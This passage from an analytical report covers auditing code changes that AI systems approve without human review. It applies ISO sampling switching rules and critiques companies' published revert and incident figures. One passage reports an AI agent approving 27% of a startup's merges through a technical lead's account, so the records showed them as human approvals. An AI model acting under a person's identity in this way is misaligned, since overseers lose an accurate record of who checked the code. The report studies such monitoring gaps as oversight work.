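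The plan suits the company less well as a complete system. At a rate of 3%, reviewing everything is clearly worth the money, but the plan reviews only about half of the changes, because eventually 100 in a row will be clean by luck. The plan also assumes that the inspector finds a defect immediately. The company audits changes after they merge, often in the following week, so several hundred more could skip review before the company went back to reviewing everything. At 3%, the sampling phase lasts only 667 changes on average, so a week's delay would nearly double the number that merge unread.

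### ISO 2859-1's switching rules

ISO 2859-1 is the main international standard for inspecting production that comes in lots. It goes back to a US military standard, MIL-STD 105, according to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026). According to the new edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), its switching rules are meant to protect the buyer automatically when quality falls and to reward a consistently good producer with less inspection.

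FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, which advises on food inspection, sets out the main rules of the 1999 edition, and a chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* adds the remaining conditions:

1. Start with normal inspection.
2. If two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, switch to tightened inspection, which has a stricter pass mark.
3. If five lots in a row then pass, return to normal.
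4. If five lots fail during tightened inspection, stop the inspections altogether. The buyer accepts nothing more on the strength of a sample.
5. After a long run of good lots, which the inspector measures with a score that must reach 30, switch to reduced inspection with a smaller sample. One failed lot ends it.

The 2026 edition adds another reward, skip-lot inspection, in which some randomly chosen lots are not inspected. Instron's *Acceptance Sampling* shows how a producer might earn it under one type of plan. A lot that passes on its first sample adds 5 points if it would also have passed under the next stricter limit, and 3 if not. Any other result resets the score to zero. The producer needs at least ten acceptances in a row and 50 points within 20 lots.

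These methods apply to more than manufactured goods. ISO lists maintenance records and administrative procedures among the things an organization can inspect this way, and Vandenbemden notes that "supplier" in the new switching table includes internal suppliers, which for the company would be the team that runs the triage. ISO also says to treat each production process separately, which is a reason to keep separate records for a bot that makes thousands of similar edits and for changes that people write.

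Suppose the company treats each week as a lot, and a week fails if its 23 audits find any defect. The two-in-five rule would then detect bad triage sooner than the CUSUM chart, but would also raise many more false alarms.

| Audited rate | Two failed weeks in five | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34 weeks | about 5 years |
| 1% | 13 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 3% | 4.1 weeks | 6 weeks |

Which rule is better depends on what an alarm costs. If the company responds with two weeks of full review, a false alarm when the rate is 0.5% costs $60,000 in reviews and saves $30,000 in defects, for a net loss of $30,000. Over a year, the two-in-five rule would waste about $40,000 more than CUSUM. But it would save about $113,000 each time the rate jumped to 3%, because it would catch the jump nearly two weeks sooner. The two-in-five rule is therefore worth using if such jumps happen at least once every three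 years. Treating each quarter as a lot would be a mistake, because the company would have to wait for a second bad quarter before it acted.

Reduced inspection is a poor bargain for code. Cutting audits from 23 a week to 10 would save $650 a week, but at a 3% defect rate, the third defect would take ten weeks to appear instead of 4.3. The extra delay would cost nearly $340,000, so the cut would save money overall only if jumps in the defect rate were more than ten years apart.

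A factory's buyer can refuse a failed lot, but the company's changes have already merged by the time an audit fails, so stricter pass marks alone would not protect anyone. After a failed audit, the company has to tighten the triage itself so that more of next week's changes go to human reviewers.

### A response ladder for code

Having humans review every code change is the strongest response, but it is often more than the problem requires. The company can agree in advance on four steps, each with its own trigger.

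| Step | Trigger | Extra reviews a week | Cost a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the defect and search for similar ones | Any qualifying defect | Few | Small |
| Suspend one category | Two defects in that category within four weeks | 100, for small logic changes | $5,000 |
| Lower the risk threshold so that half as many changes skip review | An alarm, with defects spread across categories | 300 | $15,000 |
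| Restore full review | A second alarm within the quarter, or no improvement after five weeks | 600 | $30,000 |

The audit reads about one change in 26, so each defect it finds represents about 26 in that week's pool. Some of those will be unrelated, but others may share its cause, such as an agent misunderstanding how a library handles time zones. An engineer should therefore describe the faulty pattern and search recently merged code for it, with an AI model's help if that is quicker. Defects found this way don't count toward the escape rate.

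When defects cluster, the company can suspend one category's right to skip review and leave the others alone. Adams and colleagues report that Meta can pause automation for any use case that triggers a safety incident. The trigger of two defects in four weeks is sensitive enough to be useful. If small logic changes have an audited defect rate of 3% and get ten audits a week, the trigger suspends them after about two months on average. A category with a 0.5% rate and eight audits a week would be falsely suspended once every three or four years.

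**Lowering the threshold.** If defects appear in several categories, the company can let only the changes with the lowest risk scores skip review. This helps most when the scores separate good changes from bad ones. Suppose the rate has risen to 3%. If the safer half of the pool has a 1% rate and the riskier half 5%, sending the riskier half to reviewers means they would see 15 of the 18 weekly escapes. If the scores don't predict defects, both halves have a 3% rate, and nine escapes a week still merge unread. The company should give this step a deadline. In five weeks it would audit 115 changes from the smaller pool, and it would expect to find three or four defects if the rate there were 3%.

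**Restoring full review.** Above the 1% limit, these reviews save more than they cost. The main obstacle is finding more than 11 engineers to do them. The company should agree with its managers beforehand whose other work will stop. Otherwise, it probably won't restore full review when the alarm goes off.

A failed week stays on the record even after the team repairs the defect. The ISO rules similarly count only a lot's original inspection, not the result after a producer fixes and resubmits the lot.

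### Events that should trigger action at once

Some events justify tightening the triage before any statistical alarm, most clearly a critical escape such as lost data or a wrong charge to customers, whether an audit or a customer finds it. If critical defects occurred at the company's limit of about one in 1,620 changes, 23 audits a week would find one only about every 70 weeks, and about 26 critical defects would merge in that time. A single finding is weak evidence that the rate is above the limit, but waiting for a second would take far too long. Suspending small logic changes for two weeks costs $10,000, so it is worthwhile if its chance of preventing another $81,000 escape is above about 12%.

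The food-container rules also separate defects by severity. For containers inspected where the food was packed, they allow a long-run average of up to 6.5 defects of all kinds per 100 units, but only 0.25 critical ones. When one class of defect triggers tightened inspection, inspectors normally tighten for every class, because whatever caused one kind of defect may cause others.

A new triage model, or new instructions for the old one, should also prompt an immediate response, because past audits tested only the old triage. A major new version of a coding agent that writes many of the skipped changes should do the same. Full review would usually be excessive. The company can keep using the old triage to decide which changes skip review while the new one labels the same changes without affecting those decisions, and audit a sample of the changes the new one would have let through.

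A sudden change in volume is another warning. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, reduced inspection ends when production becomes irregular, even if every recent lot has passed. If the number of changes skipping review grows from 600 to 1,200 in a week, something has changed in the code, the authors or the triage. The company should find out what, and meanwhile double the audits so that it still reads the same share. It should also suspend skipping if the audits stop, for instance during an outage that keeps the auditors busy, because skipping review is justified only while somebody is checking.

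### Loosening again

A few clean weeks are weak evidence that the trouble is over. ISO allows a return to normal inspection after five accepted lots, but at 23 audits a week, five clean weeks rule out only rates above 2.6%. A triage with a 1% rate would have five clean weeks in a row 31% of the time. *MIL-STD-1916* requires that five consecutive lots pass and that the producer has corrected the cause of the defects. The company should also require that the cause be corrected, because if nobody knows why the rate rose, a few good weeks are hard to tell from luck.

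During full review, people read every change that the triage would have let through, so the company gets 600 results a week instead of 23. If they find six or fewer defects in two weeks, or 1,200 changes, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate will be below 1%. A triage would pass this test about 97% of the time if its true rate were 0.25%, about 61% of the time at 0.5%, and about 5% of the time at 1%. The company must fix the length of the trial before it starts, for the same reason that it can't recheck an ordinary bound every week.

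These results are comparable with the audits only if the reviewers apply the written standard as carefully as the auditors do. Hurried people reading 600 changes a week will probably miss more than auditors who read 23. Factories check for this by sampling items that have already had a full inspection. ASTM (2011), a standards organization, calls this "checking inspection" and says to do it at no less than the plan's normal sampling rate. The company can continue its 23 weekly audits, drawing them from the reviewed changes and showing the auditors each change as its author first submitted it. If the auditors find defects that the reviewers missed, the company should raise its estimate of the rate before it loosens anything.

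It should then loosen review one step at a time, starting with the categories that have the best records. Documentation changes might skip review again after two weeks, while small logic changes wait for a full certification of their own. Tightening should be quicker than loosening, because each unnecessary week without full review costs $60,000 if the rate is really 3%, while each unnecessary week of full review costs $15,000 if the rate is 0.5%.

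### Certifying a redesigned triage

Correcting the cause often means changing the triage, and the defects the audit found are the best guide to what to change. But once the company has used those defects to revise the triage, it can't use the same audit to show that the new triage works.

Suppose the company audits 299 changes and finds three defects, all in code that handles time zones. It adds a rule that sends time-zone changes to a human reviewer, then runs the new triage on the old sample. The three defective changes now go to the reviewer, and the other 296 are clean. Taken at face value, this gives an upper bound of about 1%, and the company could announce that it has met its limit.

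The result would have been the same whatever the true rate. For any sample with a few defects, somebody can write a few rules that exclude them. A triage that sent only the three defective changes to a reviewer would also score perfectly on the old sample, but it would make next week's changes no safer. If time-zone changes made up 2% of the pool and 10% of them were defective, the new rule would lower a true rate of 1% to about 0.8%. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the fall from three defects to none in the old sample.

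Hiding the details from the designers doesn't solve the problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even a pass or fail result carries information about where the missed items were. A team told only that its triage failed can adjust it and resubmit until it passes. With enough attempts, some version will probably pass because it happens to send the sampled defects to a reviewer.

Their remedy is to keep the two uses apart. Results that helped design one triage can help design the next, but certifying the new version requires fresh audits, drawn after the company has finalized it. The company can collect these as new changes arrive, which takes 13 weeks at the usual pace. It can also run the new version over last quarter's archive, list the changes it would have let through, and draw 299 that nobody has audited. That takes about 224 hours of auditors' time but doesn't require waiting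 for new code. The archive has a weakness, because it contains last quarter's work, and an AI model may have learned from later bug fixes which of those changes were faulty.

A company that keeps redesigning its triage also needs to watch its total risk of passing a bad version. If four bad versions a year each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 19% chance that at least one does. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari mention a more elaborate safeguard called error spending, in which the company decides in advance how to divide its total risk among the rounds. For example, it could allow 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first version would then need 368 clean audits, the second 437 and the third 505. They also mention confidence sequences for the same purpose, which the company would likewise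 have to build into the plan before anyone sees the results.

If the company defined its categories beforehand and set bounds that hold for all of them at once, it can send one category, such as small logic changes, back to reviewers and keep the bounds for the others. Those bounds still hold because the company chose among options it had already listed, rather than writing a new rule to fit the defects it found.

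A team that makes small changes to the triage every six weeks never collects enough audits of one version to certify a 1% rate. It can save up its changes and release them once a quarter, or it can run 50 audits a week.

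## What published results from teams that skip review show

Several companies that let AI approve code changes have published their results, and nearly all report few problems or none. Most count reverts or production incidents, because they already record both. Neither count measures the escape rate, and both can be far below it.

### Why reverts and incidents miss defects

Suppose the example company's 7,800 skipped changes in a quarter include 78 escapes, a rate of 1%. By the end of the quarter, somebody has noticed half of them. The team reverts one in five of those and repairs the rest with new code. That leaves about 8 reverts on record, or 0.1% of the skipped changes. These proportions are invented, but there is good reason to expect that some escapes go unnoticed and that teams repair others without reverting them.

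Some defects take months to surface, especially in code behind a feature flag that nobody has switched on, so a team that counts reverts three weeks after it stops reviewing is mostly counting the defects that surface quickly. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to track how many defects turn up at AI companies and how long each took to find. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such figures lag behind events.

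Engineers also repair far more than they revert. At PostHog, which makes tools for software developers, an AI agent approves 20% of changes. PostHog's *10,000 PRs a month is easy* reports that the company merged 4,868 changes in June 2026, including 1,997 labeled in their titles as fixes and 9 as reverts. Many of those fixes must have dealt with old or trivial bugs. But if only one in 50 repaired a serious defect in a recent change, there were about 40 such repairs, more than four times the number of reverts. PostHog takes its steady share of reverts as a sign that production isn't breaking more often. The share would also stay steady if engineers fixed any additional defects instead of reverting the changes that caused them.

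Linux kernel developers keep a better record by using a "Fixes:" label to link a repair to the patch that needed it. According to a reader's comment on LWN (2026), a Linux news site, the makers of an AI reviewer tested it on patches that had passed human review but later needed repairs, and it caught about half of the bugs. A company that adopted the label could count repairs to changes that skipped review, as well as reverts.

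Incident counts also miss some serious defects because they never interrupt anything. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates gives an example from Customer.io, which sends messages for other businesses. A programmer wrote a job that sent user activity data to an outside service. The code passed its tests, but the data also included names and email addresses, which the service would have stored. Customer.io's AI reviewer caught the leak, which otherwise would have caused no outage and probably no revert.

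The records can also attribute an incident to the wrong change. Adams and colleagues concede that this may happen at Meta when several changes land close together, and that engineers revert some changes only as a precaution. Precautionary reverts raise the count, so the number of reverts isn't even a reliable minimum for the number of faulty changes.

### What a count of zero rules out

In April 2026, Vercel reported that engineers had reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that had skipped review. The exact upper bound on the revert rate is 0.45%. Vercel used a two-sided formula to get 0.6%, which it compares with a safety threshold of 1%. Vercel also traced each rolled-back deployment to the change that triggered it and found that none of those changes had skipped review.

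Other companies also report no reverts or no incidents, but from fewer changes. Intercom had no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved changes. Bates reports no production incidents after more than 500 such changes at Customer.io. At Rewind, North reports no reverts or incidents in two weeks but doesn't say how many changes the AI approved. Rewind was merging about 40 changes a day and the AI approved about 40% of those it saw, which suggests roughly 160 approvals.

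| Company | Changes | Outcome counted | Upper bound on that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 671 | Reverts | 0.45% |
| Customer.io (Bates) | about 500 | Incidents | 0.6% |
| Rewind (North) | perhaps 160 | Reverts and incidents | 1.9% |
| Intercom | about 100 | Reverts | 3% |

These bounds assume that future changes will resemble the ones each company counted, and they apply only to the outcome in the third column. If reverts reveal one escape in ten, as in the example above, Vercel's result rules out only escape rates above about 4.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 3,000 changes without a revert. Auditors could have reached the 1% limit sooner by reading 233 of the 671 changes, chosen at random. If they had found no defects, Vercel could have ruled out seven or more detectable escapes, a rate of 1%.

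The 671 changes are also recent. If 58% of 400 changes a week skip review, 671 is about three weeks' worth, so the last of them had little time to fail unless Vercel waited before counting.

To its credit, Vercel set its stopping rules in advance. It would have ended the experiment if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the 1.7% baseline), rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or the team turned against it. But the 5.1% limit was very loose for low-risk changes, which are rarely reverted. Among those that people reviewed, the revert rate was 0.39%. The rate for skipped changes could have reached 13 times that figure without ending the experiment if the limit applied to them alone, or about 16 times if it applied to the whole repository.

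Intercom's later figures are less informative than those from its pilot. In the first four weeks of a wider rollout, AI wrote, reviewed and approved 497 changes, but the company doesn't say how many of them went wrong. Ona, which sells tools for running coding agents, doesn't report defects. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) reports that merges at the company rose from 1,316 to 4,149 in four weeks, which would mean about three times as many defects if the defect rate stayed constant.

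### Comparisons with reviewed changes

A low revert rate is stronger evidence for skipping review if similar reviewed changes were reverted at least as often. Vercel can make this comparison because authors could still ask for a review. Engineers reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that were reviewed, and Vercel says that skipping review made no measurable difference.

That is true, but the experiment could hardly have measured one. If skipping review had no effect and the two reverts fell at random among all 1,184 changes, both would land in the reviewed group with probability

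513/1,184 × 512/1,183 = 0.19

This p-value, from Fisher's exact test, is too high to suggest that skipping review is safer. At 95% confidence, the same counts are consistent with skipping review making a revert more than two and a half times as likely.

Vercel also did not assign changes to the two groups at random. Engineers who feel uneasy about a change are more likely to ask a colleague to read it, which would put the riskier changes in the reviewed group. But teams that like reviews may also write more careful code. The two effects could cancel out, but the data don't show whether they do.

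Changes recorded as reviewed may not have been read by a human. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London startup which required someone other than the author to approve every change. From October 3 to October 16, 2026, all 263 merges into its main code, excluding those by dependency bots, met that rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded it as the lead's own. Manji, who is the technical lead, kept no record of which approvals involved a human decision and can't reconstruct one now.

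If a comparison group contains changes that only an AI read, the two groups will look more alike than they should. Counting those changes as reviewed would also leave them off the list for a random audit, so the example company should keep a change on its list of skipped changes unless the approval came through an account that no agent can use.

Intercom reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. On the frontend, the figures were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom presents this as evidence for its automated approvals. But agents drive over 93% of its changes and AI alone approves only about 19%, so people probably approved most of the AI-written code. The few changes that people still write by hand may also be the difficult ones.

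### How selection produces Meta's ratios

Meta's results cover far more changes than anyone else's. Adams and colleagues report that its triage system, RADAR, has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and had a fiftieth of the incident rate. The sample is too large for chance to explain these differences, but they could easily be due to which changes were selected for RADAR.

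Even if review had no effect on incidents, a risk model could pick out the safest half of all changes, and that half might cause only 2% of incidents. Its incident rate would then be about a fiftieth of the rate in the other half. A less accurate model could produce a ratio of one-third for reverts, since the safer half would only need to account for a quarter of them. In Meta's own example of how its risk score works, unflagged changes have less than a thirteenth of the incident rate of flagged ones, and RADAR also applies several other filters.

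Skipping review could increase incidents even if the changes that skip it have a fiftieth of the usual incident rate. If the same changes would have had a hundredth of the usual rate with human review, skipping review doubled their incidents.

Meta trained its risk score mainly to predict production incidents, so the score should predict incidents better than anything else. The pool also includes many edits, such as removing unused code, that seldom take down a service even when they are wrong. Defects that escape without causing an incident may therefore follow the revert ratio of one-third more closely than the incident ratio of one-fiftieth.

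Adams and colleagues calculate the incident and revert ratios over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it didn't land. Some of these presumably went to human reviewers, and others may never have merged, in which case they couldn't have caused incidents. If none of the 203,570 merged, the changes that RADAR landed had about 1/31 of the usual incident rate, rather than 1/50, and a little over half the usual revert rate.

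The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't causal, that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident. It leaves defect escape rates to future work. Its claim that safety held steady when Meta relaxed the risk threshold is weaker than it sounds, because it reports one total for the whole rollout instead of separate rates before and after.

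### Track records and deferred reviews

Before Meta's runbooks can skip review, they need 60 days without a production incident, a low revert rate, a low rate of human rejections and a minimum number of landed changes. This is a sensible rule, but a clean record is stronger evidence when a runbook lands more changes. Meta's caps on runbooks range from 10 to 2,000 changes a day. Sixty clean days at 10 changes a day rule out incident rates above 0.5%, while the same period at 2,000 a day rules out rates above 0.0025%.

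The rejection rate is the most useful part of the record, because it comes from people who read the code. At the time of the study, people had asked for or made revisions to 41% of the changes that Meta's AI editing tool landed. Many of those revisions may have concerned style. Once a runbook skips review, Meta loses most of this information and has to rely on reverts and incidents.

Meta has a process that comes close to an audit for changes that people write. A change that passes RADAR's first set of checks can ship at once, and a person reviews it afterwards unless it also passes a stricter set of checks.

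Adams and colleagues don't report what the deferred reviews found. If reviewers recorded, by a written standard, whether each change contained a qualifying defect, Meta would know the audited rate for that whole group. The result wouldn't apply to the changes whose reviews Meta waived, which passed stricter checks and ought to be safer. But Meta could require review for a small random sample of those changes, and send a small random sample of its bots' changes to the same reviewers. Auditing one in a hundred of the 331,720 landed changes would take about 3,300 audits. If all were clean, Meta could rule out an audited rate above 0.09%. With 299 clean audits, covering fewer than one in a thousand changes, it could still rule out a rate above 1%.

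### Agreement with human reviewers

Rewind tracks how often human reviewers agree with its AI's approvals, which comes closer to measuring the quality of the AI's judgment. North reported in June 2026 that reviewers agreed with about 99% of the approvals they checked. Rewind had required 90% agreement before it let the AI approve changes on its own.

The changes in this comparison weren't a random sample of those the AI approved. In the first week, the AI didn't control which changes could merge, so people still reviewed everything. For the second week, the figure covers only the AI-approved changes that someone also chose to review. North doesn't report the two weeks separately. In both weeks, the AI posted its verdict on the change, where the human reviewer could see it before deciding.

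Agreement is also easy when nearly every change is acceptable. At Vercel, reviewers formally requested revisions on 0.9% of low-risk changes. A program that approved every low-risk change without reading it would have agreed with them 98% or 99% of the time, depending on whether Vercel's figure includes the changes nobody reviewed. Cases where the AI and a hurried reviewer both miss a defect also count as agreement.

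North warns that the sample is small and that many of the changes were routine, such as one-line updates to use a new version of an internal library. Rewind expects a harder mix of changes as it adds more of its code. It should then report the library updates separately, so that dozens of near-identical changes don't hide a lower agreement rate on everything else.

### The case against mandatory review

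Besides citing their revert counts, the companies argue that the review they gave up was catching very little, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Voss cites a study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of changes without a comment. In a Mozilla study cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved code.

During Vercel's experiment, one rollback involved an actual incident, caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The AI had labeled the change high-risk, and a person reviewed and approved it anyway. Similarly, Intercom says that people had approved every product change that ever caused an outage there. These cases show that reviewers can approve harmful changes, but they don't show how well review works. When people must approve every change, they will have approved every one that causes an outage,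 however many other harmful changes they stopped.

Review may also improve when each person has fewer changes to review. At Vercel, each reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Some of that rise may be due to the AI's warnings, which appeared on the same changes. The share of high-risk changes that people approved after hardly looking at them barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

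This is a strong argument against paying for the old kind of review, but it isn't evidence that the skipped code is sound. If reviewers catch only 20% of defects, reviewing the example company's skipped changes breaks even at an escape rate of 5%. At that rate, 30 escapes would merge each week, and $30,000 of review would stop six of them. The company would be right to skip review but would still have a serious quality problem.

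An audit could reveal that problem if the auditors read more closely than the reviewers did. Manji's two engineers say their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines.

### When to check every change

Some teams merge so few AI-approved changes that they can check all of them. In an example Mirage published in 2026, a weekly check covers every AI-approved merge, 12 in all, and looks more for misclassified changes than for defects. A person can often tell within minutes that a change touches login code and should have gone to a reviewer, but this kind of check will pass a correctly classified change that doesn't work.

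If only 12 changes a week skip review, auditing all of them makes more sense than sampling. That is 156 changes a quarter, and a team would have to read 121 of them and find no problems to rule out two or more detectable escapes. It might as well read the other 35, which would cost $1,750 at $50 each. Twelve audits a week take about nine hours. With 1,000 changes a quarter, about 260 clean audits can rule out a 1% rate, so sampling saves three-quarters of the work. With the example company's 7,800 changes, it saves 96%.

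Auditing every change removes sampling error from the quarter's result, but the auditors may still miss defects, and the next quarter may be different. Even if all 156 changes were sound, a triage process that let through defects 1.9% of the time would produce such a quarter one time in twenty. Fully auditing every change after it merges also saves no reading time, and its only benefit is that authors don't have to wait for review before merging.

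A full check is most useful for a short period after a team starts to skip review. Framer, which makes software for building websites, closely monitored its AI-approved changes for a month. *Cursor's Automated PR approval system at Framer* reports that people found none they would have firmly rejected. One of its repositories had 155 such changes in 30 days, few enough to read. However, "firmly rejected" is a vaguer test than a written standard, and the account doesn't say whether somebody read each change in full. Framer still notifies the relevant team whenever an AI-approved change merges, so anyone can review it afterwards, but the changes people choose to open aren't a random sample.

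### The missing random audit

As of December 2026, no company appears to have published a random audit of changes that skipped review that reports the sample size, the definition of a defect and the number of defects found. Rewind's quarterly review includes a sample of its AI's comments, which can reveal false alarms and changes in the AI's behavior. Sampling comments is a poor way to find defects the AI missed, because it usually won't have commented on them.

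The closest published example is from Anthropic. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, explains that it logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and that people review a sample weighted toward riskier changes. Staff also try to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, which resembles planting defects to measure detection. Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Detection rates like this are rarely published, and this one covers only bugs serious enough to cause an incident.

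In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), members of Anthropic's Claude Code team describe how the team decided which code people could stop reviewing. People reviewed everything at first, then stopped reviewing particular files once the AI reviewer was catching all the issues in them. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of tests that later versions of the reviewer must pass, which should keep the reviewer from repeating known mistakes. But "all the issues" can only mean the ones somebody found, and incidents reveal only defects that caused visible damage.

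Anthropic doesn't publish how many approvals people sample, how it weights the sample, or what they find. Without the weights, readers couldn't calculate an escape rate even if they had a count of the defects found.
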